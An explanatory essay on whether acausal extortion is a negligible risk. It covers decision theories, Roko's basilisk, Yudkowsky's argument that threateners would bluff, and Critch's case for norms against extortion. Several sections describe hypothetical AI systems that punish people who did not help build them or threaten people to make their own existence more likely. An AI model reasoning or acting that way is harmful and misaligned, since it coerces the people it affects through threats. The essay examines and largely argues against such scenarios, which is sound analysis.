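# Is Acausal Extortion a Negligible Risk? The Skeptical Case and the Replies

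## What acausal extortion is and what it would take to work

Acausal extortion is a threat between two agents who have no contact with each other. One of them, the threatener, would harm the other, the target, unless the target meets a demand. Any force the threat has comes from reasoning alone. The target works out what the threatener would do, the threatener works out how the target would respond, and the target complies on that basis. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of what it means to choose well, and specifically to a dispute about how to choose when other agents can predict the choice. It became widely known through a 2010 post on an internet forum, and much of the debate since has taken place in forum posts and online essays. Many participants think such threats cannot work, for several separate reasons. Others accept much of this for human beings today but still think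 the problem may matter for advanced AI systems, which might model one another closely.

### An ordinary threat in numbers

Tobias Baumann, who writes about preventing large-scale future suffering, works through a simple threat in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and each values every dollar equally. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press. She tells Bob that she will press it unless he sends her $1,000. Four outcomes are possible.

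| Outcome | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses | $9,500 | $0 |
| Bob refuses and Alice does not press | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Suppose Bob thinks Alice will press the button with probability q if he refuses. Refusing then costs him $10,000 × q on average, and paying costs him $1,000, so he does better to pay whenever q is above 10%. Now suppose Alice is certain to press if Bob refuses, and Bob pays with probability p. Her average gain is $1,000 × p − $500 × (1 − p), which is positive when p is above one third. These terms favor the threatener, since Alice stands to gain twice what she stands to lose, and pressing the button costs Bob twenty times as much as it costs her.

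The threat is weakest after Bob has refused, because pressing the button then costs Alice $500 and gains her nothing. If she considers only future consequences, she will not press it, and if Bob knows this he can safely refuse. Extortionists therefore need something that makes following through worthwhile, such as a reputation with future victims, or unavoidable, such as a way of binding themselves. Sometimes they can carry out part of the threat to show that they mean it. Bob can announce in public that he never gives in, so that by paying he would lose his credibility as well as $1,000. He can also retaliate. In Baumann's example, he has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If Bob is certain to use it whenever Alice uses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500, and she profits on average only if the probability that he pays is above five sevenths.

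This has the same payoff structure as haggling over a price, since Bob's payment leaves both of them better off than the worst case. Baumann separates extortion from trade by comparing each with a default, roughly what would happen if each agent simply pursued its own ends. Trade leaves both parties better off than the default, whereas extortion threatens one of them with an outcome worse than the default. He admits that the default is vague. The distinction still matters for agents without contact, because decision theorists also discuss acausal trade, in which agents who never meet cooperate for mutual benefit, each acting on its model of the other.

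### Taking the message away

Bob learns from Alice's message that she is threatening him and what she wants, and he gets some evidence of how serious she is. Later she can see whether the money has arrived. If they were in places that could never exchange anything, Bob would have to infer that an agent like Alice exists, that she can harm something he cares about, and that she would do so if he refused. The demand would have to be for some act that he can perform where he is and that she values from afar, since he could not pay her. Alice would also have to infer whether he had performed it.

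Alice also lacks most of the usual ways to make a threat credible. No bystander watches what she does, and she cannot carry out part of the threat as a demonstration. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a milder version of this problem, in which a threatener who could act only in the distant future, long after the conflict is over, may struggle to show any commitment now.

Knowing more about the other side does not determine who wins. Baumann considers two agents who can simulate each other perfectly, meaning that each can run a detailed model of the other to see what it would do. It seems plausible that the target refuses and the threatener, foreseeing this, makes no threat. It seems just as plausible that the threatener commits to the harm and the target, foreseeing this, gives in. He finds no obvious solution even in this extreme case. He also mentions an argument that the worse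 predictor has the advantage, because it can commit itself and the better predictor will see the commitment and have to adapt to it. An acausal threat requires accurate modelling, but that modelling may help the target as easily as the threatener.

### Choosing when others can predict the choice

Whether a target should let an unseen agent influence it at all depends on a disagreement about rational choice, which is usually introduced with Newcomb's problem. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

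Followers of causal decision theory (CDT), the rule that one should choose the act with the best causal effects, take both boxes. The predictor has already acted, so nothing the agent does now can change the contents, and the two boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Followers of evidential decision theory (EDT) choose the act they would most like to learn they had chosen, and they take only the opaque box. If the predictor is right 80% of the time, the expected payoff given that choice is $800,000, compared with $201,000 given the choice to take both. Taking one box has the higher expected payoff at any accuracy above 50.05%. Defenders of CDT reply that the predictor is rewarding people who choose badly, and that a friend who could see inside the opaque box would always advise taking both.

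Functional decision theory (FDT) also recommends taking one box, but for a different reason. Its followers choose as if they were setting the output of their decision procedure everywhere anyone runs or predicts it, including in the predictor's forecast. EDT and FDT disagree when a choice is only a symptom of something. Suppose a gene causes both an illness and a liking for a harmless food. On a simple reading of EDT, one should avoid the food because eating it is evidence of having the gene, though some defenders say that noticing the craving already provides that evidence. A follower of FDT eats the food, because having the gene does not depend on anyone's decision procedure.

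The same split appears in the prisoner's dilemma, where the two agents have equal standing. In the version on the LessWrong Wiki, the reference pages of the forum where much of this debate took place, two players who both cooperate get $10 each and two who both defect get $1 each. If only one defects, he gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does. But if the other player is an exact copy, certain to make the same choice, the only possible outcomes are $10 each or $1 each. CDT followers still defect, because they treat the copy's choice as independent of their own, while followers of EDT and FDT cooperate. If the other player matches the agent's choice only with probability c, cooperating brings an average of $10 × c and defecting brings $15 − $14 × c, so cooperating is better only when c is above 62.5%. In Newcomb's problem a predictor barely better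 than a coin toss was enough, because the larger prize was a thousand times the smaller one.

An updateless policy is a plan of responses that an agent chooses as if it had not yet learned its situation, and then follows. The cryptographer Wei Dai set out the idea in a forum post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. In one of his examples, a predictor asks the agent for $100 if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent a prize, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Suppose the prize is $10,000 and the predictor is reliable. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $100, so followers of CDT and EDT refuse. Before the toss, a plan to pay has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), while a plan to refuse is worth nothing.

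Once Bob has refused, Alice is in much the same position as the agent after heads. Pressing the button is now a loss, though planning to press it might have been worthwhile. This is why acausal extortion is a puzzle mainly for people who reject CDT. A threatener who follows CDT and has no outside means of binding itself will not press, so targets might ignore it, as Baumann notes. One who follows an updateless policy might press. But a target can choose a policy of refusing in the same way, and nothing in the formalism favours the threatener. Baumann adds that a sufficiently updateless agent could give up extortion even when it would profit, reasoning that it might just as easily have been the target.

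### The 2010 post and the ban

In July 2010 a user named Roko combined these ideas on LessWrong, a community blog that Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded. Yudkowsky worked on how to give safe goals to AI systems more capable than people. He had proposed timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT. He had also sketched a goal for such a system, called coherent extrapolated volition, which was to pursue what humans want in a way that left room for moral progress.

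In the LessWrong Wiki's reconstruction, Roko's argument begins with two agents who live at different times. Suppose the earlier agent knows the later one's program exactly and is certain that the later one will exist. Suppose also that the program treats her well if she left it money and badly if she did not. Her knowledge of the program then seems enough to make her pay, although nobody has sent her anything. The later agent can learn what she did but cannot causally affect her choice. If it followed causal decision theory, it would gain nothing by punishing a choice she had already made, and she could see this by reading its program. An agent that followed timeless decision theory or an updateless policy might reason that her accurate model of it links her decision to its own, as the choices of two copies are linked, and might therefore have a motive to follow through.

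Roko then applied this to Yudkowsky's proposed goal, coherent extrapolated volition. A system with that goal would want to exist as early as possible, so, he suggested, it might have committed itself to punishing people who knew about risks to humanity's survival and did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. He concluded that nobody should build such a system, and in the discussion he said he wanted a replacement that could not use negative incentives on people. Later retellings often presented the post as an appeal for donations rather than a criticism of the goal.

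Yudkowsky answered with an angry comment, deleted the post and its discussion, and banned the subject from the site for about five years. In the comment, he argued that agents could engage in every beneficial acausal trade and ignore every attempt at acausal blackmail. He also wrote that only very detailed reasoning about a would-be threatener could give it a motive, and he doubted that anyone, himself included, knew enough to reason in such detail. He later called his reaction foolish and said that he had never thought Roko's argument was correct. He had worried that some unknown variant might survive the obvious objections, and he saw no benefit to anyone in spreading the idea.

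LessWrong's ban on discussing the argument spread it. Within months an anonymous editor at RationalWiki, an outside site, wrote that LessWrong's users believed the argument, having inferred this from Yudkowsky's comments. The passage grew into a full article, which remained the main source for several years because nobody could discuss the matter on LessWrong. By then the argument was known as "Roko's basilisk", "basilisk" being slang for information that harms whoever learns it. In 2014 the webcomic xkcd mentioned it and the magazine Slate published a long piece on it. A scholarly article, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, has since discussed such thought experiments as a kind of implicit religion.

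The forum did not accept the argument. According to the LessWrong Wiki, commenters broadly rejected it at the time, mostly on the grounds that a later agent would have no reason to spend resources on punishing past decisions. The wiki's editors are forum members and have an interest in saying so, but survey results agree with them. The *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016) covers 3,083 respondents from the forum and the blogs around it. Of the 1,469 who answered a question on whether Roko's argument was correct, 1,055 (71.8%) said no. Another 339 (23.1%) said yes but thought that its conclusions did not apply for other reasons, and 75 (5.1%) said yes without reservation, eight of whom had also said that they did not know what the argument was. Of the 804 who had ever worried about it, 711 put their longest spell of worry at an hour or less. The respondents were volunteers and six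 years had passed, so the survey is weak evidence about opinion in 2010, but the 5.1% who accepted the argument outright are far fewer than outside accounts suggested.

### Five conditions

Rejecting Roko's scenario leaves open whether some other acausal threat could work. For a target, the thing that matters is how far its own choice shifts the chance of harm. Write H for the size of the harm and D for the cost of the demand. Complying makes sense only if

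(probability of harm after refusing − probability of harm after complying) × H > D.

With Bob's figures the difference has to exceed ten percentage points. A target who expects harm at 30% whatever it does has no reason to comply, however bad the harm. For a follower of CDT with no causal route to the threatener the difference is always zero. Followers of EDT or FDT can find a difference above zero, provided that the two agents' choices really are linked. Without a message, such a link can support a threat only under these conditions:

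1. The target can model the threatener. It needs to know, well enough to act on, that there is an agent who would harm it after a refusal and spare it otherwise. Skeptics say that no human being knows anything of the kind. Yudkowsky added in 2014 that a threatener would rather bluff, which means letting the target expect the harm without being disposed to inflict it.
2. The threatener's conduct depends on the target's choice. An agent that harms everyone or no one exerts no pressure, so the threatener needs an accurate picture of what this particular target does. The objections here concern prediction: general reasoning about the target may be too crude, and a detailed simulation may cost more than compliance is worth.
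3. Carrying out the threat pays. A policy of harming those who refuse has to earn more from the targets who comply than it spends on the rest. Skeptics doubt that it can, because the harm comes after the choice that it was meant to influence. Some also argue that powerful agents would settle on norms that make extortion expensive.
4. The target can identify the demand. Bob knew what Alice wanted because she told him. A target who hears nothing has to pick one demand out of all those that conceivable threateners might make. For any such demand it can also imagine a counter-threat, a threat that punishes compliance with the first, and on one skeptical view the two cancel.
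5. The target would give in. If it has a settled policy of refusing, a threatener that predicts this correctly has nothing to gain.

A skeptic needs only one of these conditions to fail. But their separate probabilities can't simply be multiplied, because the conditions depend on one another. If the threatener foresees a refusal, it no longer gains by carrying out the threat. If the threatener and the target can read each other's programs, each knows more about the other. Five independent conditions at 50% each would hold jointly about 3% of the time. If three of them stood or fell together, the figure would be 12.5%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that assuming independence can make the joint probability look much too low.

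### What "negligible" can mean

People who call the risk negligible may mean different things, and an argument for one claim may not support the others. The most modest claim is that acausal extortion poses no danger to people now. Human ignorance is enough to support this claim, whichever decision theory is right. A person who cannot inspect a distant agent's program, and cannot tell a real disposition to do harm from a bluff, is not in the position of the earlier agent in Roko's argument.

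The claim that advanced AI systems are also safe from acausal extortion goes further. The appeal to ignorance is much weaker here, since such systems might know a great deal about one another. A skeptic has to argue from incentives, norms among powerful agents, or the target's ability to refuse. The theory is unfinished on this point. According to the LessWrong Wiki, nobody has formally demonstrated that the decision theories in the family of timeless decision theory and FDT give in to blackmail, and nobody has formally solved the problem of defining an equilibrium free of blackmail.

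Others mean that the subject does not merit research. A low probability is not enough to show this, because the answer also depends on how much harm is at stake, whether research could reduce it, and what the researchers would otherwise do. Baumann points out that extortion destroys value overall, so agents who do not know whether they will be threateners or targets share an interest in general measures against it. He leaves open whether these measures are worthwhile for the average agent, and he notes that each agent has an incentive to leave the work to others.

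## The view that a threatener would bluff and no human could tell

The claim that acausal extortion poses no danger to people now rests mainly on an argument that Yudkowsky made on Reddit in 2014. He argued that a person would have to overcome very large obstacles before her thoughts could give a future AI system a real incentive to harm her, and that nobody alive knew enough to do so. He did not claim to prove that such threats are impossible. Raymond Arnold, a moderator of LessWrong, quoted the argument in full in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (Raemon, 2023) and still thought it a fairly good explanation.

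### Harm that comes too late

The most obvious obstacle is that carrying out the threat leaves the threatener worse off, as with Alice's button once Bob has refused. Yudkowsky notes that CDT captures this point precisely, since nothing a threatener does later can improve the past.

Game theorists found the same difficulty with ordinary threats. In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten published the chain-store paradox. A chain has shops in 20 towns, and in each town, one after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, it earns 1 and the chain earns 5. If the rival enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which leaves both with 0.

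The chain would like every rival to expect a price war. But in the last town it has no later rivals to deter, so it will share the market, and the rival, knowing this, will enter. The rival in the nineteenth town can work this out and see that a price war there would not influence the last town, so it will enter too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town. All 20 rivals enter and the chain earns 40, compared with 100 if it had deterred them all. Selten found no flaw in the logic, but he said that in the chain's place he would fight the early rivals anyway.

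Later theorists explained why that could be sensible. In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, supposed that rivals see a small chance that the chain likes price wars for their own sake. A chain that dislikes them can then gain by fighting early, because each price war makes the remaining rivals more inclined to think that it is the aggressive kind. With Selten's payoffs, a rival stays out if it thinks a price war more likely than not, so if there were only one town, the chance that the chain is the aggressive kind would have to exceed one half. In Kreps and Wilson's model that threshold halves with every additional town, so with 20 towns to go, a chance of about one in a million is enough to keep the first rival out.

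Punishment can therefore be worthwhile, but only because later rivals see what happened to earlier ones before they decide. A threatener whose targets all chose before it existed has no such rivals to influence. It may want to impress its contemporaries, but it could do that more convincingly by punishing one of them for refusing an open demand.

A plan that the targets can read is a closer counterpart to reputation. If the rivals could inspect binding instructions to the chain's managers, the chain could deter them without ever starting a price war. If the threatener follows an updateless policy, its disposition could serve as those instructions, and the target would predict it instead of learning from experience as the rivals do. A one-off threat across time could then work in principle, provided the target can read the plan.

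It is also unclear why a threatener would have such a plan for people who came before it. A LessWrong user called Tailcalled argued that an agent that starts out following CDT may have reason to make itself keep acausal bargains, but only those that begin after the change, because it sees no benefit in trying to influence the past. In Selten's game, a chain that committed itself after the fourth town would gain from the fifth town on but could not change what had happened in the first four.

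*Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, an April 2026 post by another user that readers voted down, disputes this. The reply is that Newcomb's problem shows the restriction is a mistake, because the same decision procedure determines both the choice and the earlier prediction of it. An agent that already accepted FDT or followed an updateless policy could agree, but this does not show that an agent starting from CDT would come to reason that way. Nobody knows which decision theory advanced AI systems will follow.

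### Why a threatener would bluff

Yudkowsky rejects CDT, so his case does not rely on late punishment being pointless. CDT makes late punishment pointless for the same reason that it recommends defecting against an exact copy, so anyone who believes that copies should cooperate loses the simplest reason to dismiss the threat. Yudkowsky concedes this and counts his own timeless decision theory among the challenges to CDT.

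Yudkowsky still holds that cooperation without contact works only under strict conditions. In his theory, the players in a prisoner's dilemma must know certain things about each other, even when both are trying to cooperate. Exact copies are assumed to have this knowledge, but a player facing a stranger has to establish that the stranger will cooperate if and only if the player does. Yudkowsky thinks that two AI systems might manage it if they knew each other very well and strongly wanted to cooperate. He wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even if they were trying to.

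This much knowledge is necessary because each player would do best by deceiving the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player does best by defecting while the other cooperates in the belief that he will too. For a threatener, the equivalent of defecting is not carrying out the harm. It would like the target to expect the harm and comply, without using any resources on targets who refuse.

With Baumann's figures, suppose that half of all targets in Bob's position pay whether or not Alice would carry out her threat, because they can't see which she would do. If she always presses the button after a refusal, she gains $1,000 from half of them and loses $500 on the other half, for an average of $250. If she never presses it, she averages $500. Sincere threats are therefore profitable, but bluffing is more profitable whenever the target can't tell the difference. Sincerity is worth the expense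 only if it makes the target sufficiently more likely to pay, and how much more likely depends on the stakes.

A target who follows this reasoning will expect a bluff and refuse, which leaves the threatener with even less reason to do anything. The target could change this only by learning enough to tell a sincere threatener from a bluffer. Yudkowsky asks why anyone would make that effort, since it would give the threatener an incentive to follow through.

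In ordinary extortion, the victim usually wants to know whether the threat is serious. The extortionist has made up their mind by the time the victim hears the threat, so finding out can only help the victim. But if the threatener's seriousness depends on whether the target could detect it, as it may in acausal extortion, the target is safer being unable to tell.

### How much a target would have to know

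In Arnold's version of the argument, making a specific, conditional deal with an AI system would require simulating it in high resolution. He writes that "A human vaguely imagining a hypothetical future AI does not count." Before trying it, he would want a brain at least the size of a planet and to have spent a lot of time on moral philosophy and rationality. By then, he adds, he would probably also know how to trade with distant agents who do not extort.

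A later LessWrong answer, addressed to a user who feared having thought about the subject too deeply, described more concretely what modelling the threatener would require. It would look like doing mathematics or working through a specific design. The target would have to establish how well they can model the threatener's model of them, and whether the threatener can tell that they can tell what it would really do. Someone who has only philosophized in general terms is nowhere near this, and a highly capable threatener would know it. Such a threatener could behave menacingly in any model the target might form and then not carry out the threat, because nothing in the target's thinking would depend on whether it did.

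The dissenting user in *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* objects that the target need not model the whole of the threatener, because most of a vast mind has no bearing on this one decision. On this view, the argument for carrying out threats is the only part that matters, and it is short enough for a human to follow. Arnold's own post lends the objection some support. He reports AI researcher Andrew Critch's view that agents without contact would mostly rely on short proofs about one another, because simulations take a great deal of computation. The target may therefore not need a planet-sized brain to predict what the threatener will do.

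The argument that the threatener would bluff is as short as the argument that it would punish, and the target has to know which one the threatener will act on. A human would need the threatener's design or a proof about it to know this, and has neither. The dissenting user considers a threatener that runs through the argument for punishment in an isolated part of its mind and then ignores the result. The user answers that in theories like FDT the reasoning settles what both agents should conclude, so if the threatener can discard the argument, the human was mistaken to think it sound. That is correct, and it supports the skeptic. If the threatener can bluff, the argument for punishment is unsound, and a person convinced by it is wrong about the threatener and has gained no influence over it.

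The worried user on the forum compared the problem to chess. Nobody can predict a strong chess program's exact moves, but anyone who knows the rules can say that it will usually give up a pawn before a queen. Similarly, a person might know roughly what a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people) would want without being able to model it in detail. Another participant replied that people understand chess well and have long experience of it, but have no comparable theory of how superintelligences would treat distant agents. The comparison also doesn't answer the bluffing argument, because a target who is sure only that the threatener pursues its goals efficiently has more reason to expect it to avoid spending resources on the harm.

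The same user pointed out that Yudkowsky had seemed to endorse cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma with an alien agent from another universe, although no human could model such an agent closely. If a rough model is enough for trade, it would seem to be enough for extortion too. Yudkowsky's 2014 position is that trade also requires strong knowledge, and he may have been assuming such knowledge in the earlier case. Even if a looser standard applied to trade, it would not have to apply to extortion, because both parties to a trade want each other's promises to be reliable and have a reason to make them easy to verify, while a target has no interest in a threat being reliable.

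A comment under *Worrying less about acausal extortion* raises a harder objection. The commenter does not see why the threatener must bluff if inflicting the harm slightly raises the probability that people comply and the threatener values their compliance highly enough. Fear alone cannot make compliance depend on the harm, because the target would be afraid whether or not the harm followed. The target's expectations would have to track, at least faintly, whether the threatener would really carry out the threat. Yudkowsky's argument gives a good reason to think that human expectations track this very badly, but it does not show that they don't track it at all, and with a large enough stake even a faint connection might make inflicting the harm worthwhile.

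The participant who had asked for mathematics recalled an earlier discussion in which somebody asked whether a superintelligence could push the relevant probability below about one in a trillion trillion. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, answered, "Flatly: yes." The reason offered was that the superintelligence would know that the person could not know what it would do. This explains why the link should be extremely weak, but it does not yield a number, and nobody in the exchange derived one.

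Yudkowsky also wrote that there were other obstacles, which he was leaving out in case someone found a way around the ones he had described. The dissenting user wonders whether he has such arguments or merely wanted to reassure people. Nobody else can check arguments he hasn't published, so they add little to the case.

### Threateners that do not calculate

The bluffing argument applies to a threatener that would rather not spend resources on the harm. An agent that harms refusers out of spite has no reason to bluff, because it wants to do the harm. In the chain-store game, the mere possibility that a threatener is spiteful gives even one that isn't a reason to build a reputation for carrying out threats, so the case deserves an answer.

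A target would still need grounds for thinking that the agent's spite falls on those who refuse one particular demand, since spite toward those who comply would be a reason to refuse. In a one-off case, there are also no later towns to magnify a small suspicion, so Bob's suspicion would have to exceed the threshold of ten percentage points on its own. A greater harm would lower that threshold in proportion, but he would still need some reason to connect the harm with refusal.

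One forum participant listed five things that would all have to be true, among them that the threatener could reconstruct the target's mind, that it had a motive such as anger for harming someone who could no longer affect anything, and that no other powerful agent stopped it from wasting the resources. The participant put the overall chance at about one in ten billion, give or take two orders of magnitude, but gave no figures for the separate steps, so the estimate is best read as an expression of strong doubt. The worried user replied that the threatener need not be angry, only able to follow the logic. But a threatener that acts from calculation rather than spite would prefer to bluff.

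People might also build a system that punishes everyone who did not help to build it. Its designers could program it to carry out the punishment whether or not doing so was worthwhile, and they could publish the program so that nobody would need to guess what it would do. This would not strictly be acausal extortion, because the targets would receive a message from people who exist at the same time as they do. But it is close to the popular version of the worry, which one participant on the forum described as a prisoner's dilemma among people. Each person is safer contributing if the others are going to finish the system, though everyone would be better off if nobody contributed.

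The same participant argued that people can't get into this dilemma without first agreeing that the system to build is a punishing one rather than one of the many other kinds. Reaching that agreement is itself a difficult coordination problem, because they would have to converge on an outcome that threatens them and that none of them has a reason to choose.

Suppose that a person loses 5 by contributing, that a non-contributor would lose 100 if punished, and that a single contribution makes no noticeable difference to whether the system gets built. Contributing is then worthwhile only for someone who thinks the system has more than a 5% chance of being built. If nobody expects others to contribute, that chance is close to zero, so nobody contributes and the expectation proves correct. An expectation that everyone will contribute could also sustain itself, but something would first have to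 create it, and everyone would be worse off by at least 5.

Would-be supporters could also choose among systems, and another forum user argued that a system that rewarded its supporters and asked little of them would attract more help than one that demanded everything and only punished. A respondent objected that a system competing for support could promise anything and need not keep its word. If so, people have no more reason to believe its threats than its promises.

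A small group with unusual motives might not need general agreement. But if it could build the system without wide help, it would have little use for a threat meant to obtain that help, and only spite would remain as a reason to include it. The worried user was more concerned that a system built for ordinary reasons might adopt the policy on its own, because it would want to make its own existence more likely. Nobody would then have to coordinate on a threatening design. But because the punishment would not be programmed in, the system could decide not to spend resources on it once it existed, and people deciding beforehand could not tell whether it would carry out the threat.

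## The view that powerful agents would settle on norms against extortion

Yudkowsky argues that people are safe from acausal extortion because they know too little, so his argument doesn't cover advanced AI systems that know a great deal about one another. Another skeptical view, which does cover them, is that agents able to reason well about others they will never meet would follow widely shared norms, and that those norms would probably forbid extortion.

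### Many partners instead of one

Andrew Critch made this case in *Acausal normalcy* (2023). He starts from a common picture of acausal trade, in which two civilizations simulate each other and strike a bargain. One wants animals to live happy lives, the other wants beautiful paperclips, and each produces some of what the other wants. Critch accepts that agents without contact can have something to offer each other, but he objects to the idea that they would deal in pairs.

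If many civilizations can reason this way, each does better by working out what the others generally value and producing it, because many of them will then reward it for the same thing. Suppose one partner would return 50 units of value for a favor nobody else wants, while 1,000 partners would each return 0.2 units for something they all want. The widely wanted good brings in 200 units, four times as much. Critch adds that civilizations have some influence over what the whole group tolerates. They can agree to limit the harm members do to outsiders, and they can refuse certain kinds of trade, as countries do in an embargo.

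This gives a threatener more to consider than how one target will respond. If Alice deals only with Bob, she weighs his payment against what she would lose by pressing the button. If a thousand other agents can work out that she is the kind of agent that makes threats, she also has to weigh what she would lose if they refused to deal with her.

Critch thinks that respect for boundaries is a likely norm. He defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence, a firewall or a national border. Respecting one means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. He expects a norm like asking before entering someone's home to matter to a far wider range of beings than a norm like keeping up with fashion. Respect for boundaries would require civilizations without contact to get consent before filling another's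 surroundings with copies of themselves.

Critch does not derive a rule against extortion, but one follows easily, because a threatener tries to control what happens on the target's side of a boundary by means the target would never agree to. He concludes that no powerful information hazards about acausal trade survive clear and careful reasoning. He offers this as a considered belief rather than a theorem, though he has proved some theorems about whether such trade is feasible. He had also heard that the subject had harmed some people's mental health, which he attributes to a habit of dwelling on the worst possible trades instead of asking which trades are normal.

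### How a norm could hold without communication

An agent might support a norm only if others do, while they support it only if it does. Reasoning about this seems to go on forever. Critch's answer relies on Payor's lemma, a short result in the logic of provability. Let x stand for "every agent in the group supports the norm", and write □x for "x is provable". Suppose the agents have adopted rules that together guarantee □(□x → x) → x. In words, they will all support the norm if they can prove that a proof of their all supporting it would be enough to make it so. Universal support then follows in six steps:

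1. If x is true, then "□x → x" is true as well, by ordinary logic.
2. A proof of x therefore yields a proof that □x → x.
3. By the agents' rules, a proof that □x → x is enough for x.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □x → x.
5. Steps 1 to 4 are themselves a proof of this, so □(□x → x).
6. By the agents' rules again, x.

The agents do not have to simulate one another, and their reasoning comes to an end. But the lemma works for any x, including a bad norm, provided the agents have adopted the matching rules. It also assumes that each agent knows the others' rules. A reviewer on the forum doubted that this was the right model, because searching for proofs is computationally intractable and nobody knows how to extend the method much beyond simple programs playing the prisoner's dilemma.

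Something else therefore has to determine which norm the agents choose. Critch takes this up in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), using an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow during the day, but they have not set a place or time and cannot communicate. Critch expects most people to choose the Eiffel Tower at noon. Each person picks the answer they think the other will find most obvious, regardless of where they would like to go.

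A larger group can make the answer easier to guess. Suppose 60% of a large population would independently give one of two answers and 40% the other. The more popular answer wins a majority among 11 randomly chosen people about 75% of the time, and among 101 people about 98% of the time. Critch adds that if guessing has a downside, people take part only when they are fairly confident, and each person's willingness to take part makes the others more confident.

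This kind of convergence requires a shared background. One reader, who had lived in Paris for most of his life, would have gone to the square in front of Notre-Dame. When he asked an AI model, it chose the Eiffel Tower in English and the Notre-Dame square in French. Civilizations with no common history share far less than tourists and Parisians do, so Critch argues that they could only converge on very simple norms that nearly any civilization would recognize as useful.

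Critch uses stealing as his example, defining it as taking resources across another agent's boundary without permission, in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what. Any group that makes plans needs some of its resources to stay where it put them. It is therefore easy to explain why such a group would call stealing bad, but hard to describe a working civilization that openly calls it good. Agents trying to give the same answer would notice this difference and choose "bad". Critch repeats the reasoning for groups of groups, considering a civilization that threatens another to take over its resources, and is fairly sure the common answer would again be "bad".

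### A coalition against extorters

A rule against harming what others value in order to influence them can be stated without mentioning anyone's particular values, but an extorter's demand has to specify what the extorter wants. If a demand contained ten details with two options each, two extorters choosing at random would make the same demand about one time in a thousand. The coalition behind the general rule should therefore be much larger than the coalition behind any one demand. According to one forum participant, Yudkowsky used a similar idea in his fiction, where coalitions form against agents that set out to invert other agents' goals.

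Agents might agree to a rule against extortion because extortion leaves them worse off on average. On Baumann's figures, if Alice always carries out her threat and half of all targets pay, she gains $250 on average and each target loses $5,500 on average. An agent equally likely to be in either position loses an average of $2,625 per encounter, so it would accept any smaller cost to prevent extortion. This incentive depends on some targets refusing. If every target paid, Alice's gain would equal the target's loss, and the agent would be indifferent.

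An agent that knows it will be the threatener would still prefer extortion to be allowed. To deter it, the others must make threats cost it more than $250, which 100 agents could do by each withholding a little over $2.50 in benefits from trade. Withholding benefits need not be as pointless after the fact as pressing Alice's button, because if cooperation was conditional from the start, an extorter has failed to meet the condition. Nobody needs to inflict harm, and the extorter ends up no worse off than under Baumann's default, so the coalition is not practicing extortion itself.

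Extorters might also try to form a coalition. The worried user from the forum argued that AI systems indifferent to human welfare would all want to come into existence, and might agree on a single threat that served them all. Another participant replied that such systems would probably differ from one another as much as from systems that care about people, so there is little reason to expect them to be natural allies. Raising one system's chance of existing would lower another's. The worried user thought that the systems likely to come out of one planet's history would be closely related, which would weaken this reply, but nobody knows how closely related they would be.

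### Who would count as a party

A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* pointed out that if most civilizations lose control of the AI systems they build, misaligned AIs, meaning AIs with goals their makers did not intend, may do most of the reasoning. This makes it harder to say what the agents would agree on. It weakens the case for a norm against extortion less than the case for a norm of kindness, because agents do not need to be kind to dislike being extorted. Even two systems with strange and unrelated goals both lose when threats are carried out.

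Powerful agents could, however, adopt a norm that protects only themselves. The forum reviewer noted that the usual reason for treating others well is to be treated well in return, and that this reason is weaker for agents with little to fear. It is also unclear whether the norm would cover humans, who may not be advanced enough or may already have marked themselves as uncooperative by how they treat animals. Similarly, a commenter on the 2026 essay wrote that norms of cooperation make obvious sense between agents of roughly comparable power, but that he would need a stronger argument to believe that they protect grass.

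Critch replied that protection might be weak for grass without being zero. For beings with no power at all, he offered an insurance argument. Any agent might one day become powerless, so it has reason to want a norm of mercy toward beings that can feel. Suppose an agent would gain 5 units by exploiting a weaker being, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it will someday meet a stronger agent and lose 1,000 units by being exploited in the same way. If a norm of mercy would prevent both, the agent would give up 5 units to avoid an expected loss of 10. An agent that put the chance at 0.1% would avoid an expected loss of only 1, and would prefer no norm. Critch was fairly confident of this argument, but less so than of the one about stealing.

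People who are not parties to the norms would also be protected, because they have little that a powerful agent would want. That is reassuring only if the agent's stake in what they do is as small as their power, and anyone who fears an acausal threat assumes the stake is larger.

### Whether boundaries are a universal norm

The same reviewer thought it plausible but far from clear that boundaries would be central, and wrote that Critch had produced few compelling mathematical models to support the idea. Human morality may reflect the circumstances of one species on one planet. Other civilizations might share a norm against some shape, such as the logarithmic spiral, for reasons nobody on Earth could guess.

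Another commenter asked why civilizations would need norms if they could merge their goals into one. Critch replied that merging raises questions about boundaries too. Suppose two agents divide 10 units, and each values every unit equally. If they maximize the sum of their stated values, an agent that multiplies its own values by 100 gets everything. If they maximize the product, exaggeration makes no difference and each gets 5. The agents must therefore agree on a method before they can merge, and on how to treat any agent that has changed itself to exploit that method.

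Extortion complicates this example in a way Critch did not discuss. In bargaining theory, the product multiplies each side's gains over what it would get if they failed to agree. If Alice can threaten to leave Bob at −4 instead of 0, the maximum shifts to 7 for her and 3 for him. A norm against extortion would have to rule out −4 as the starting point, and neither way of merging goals does this by itself.

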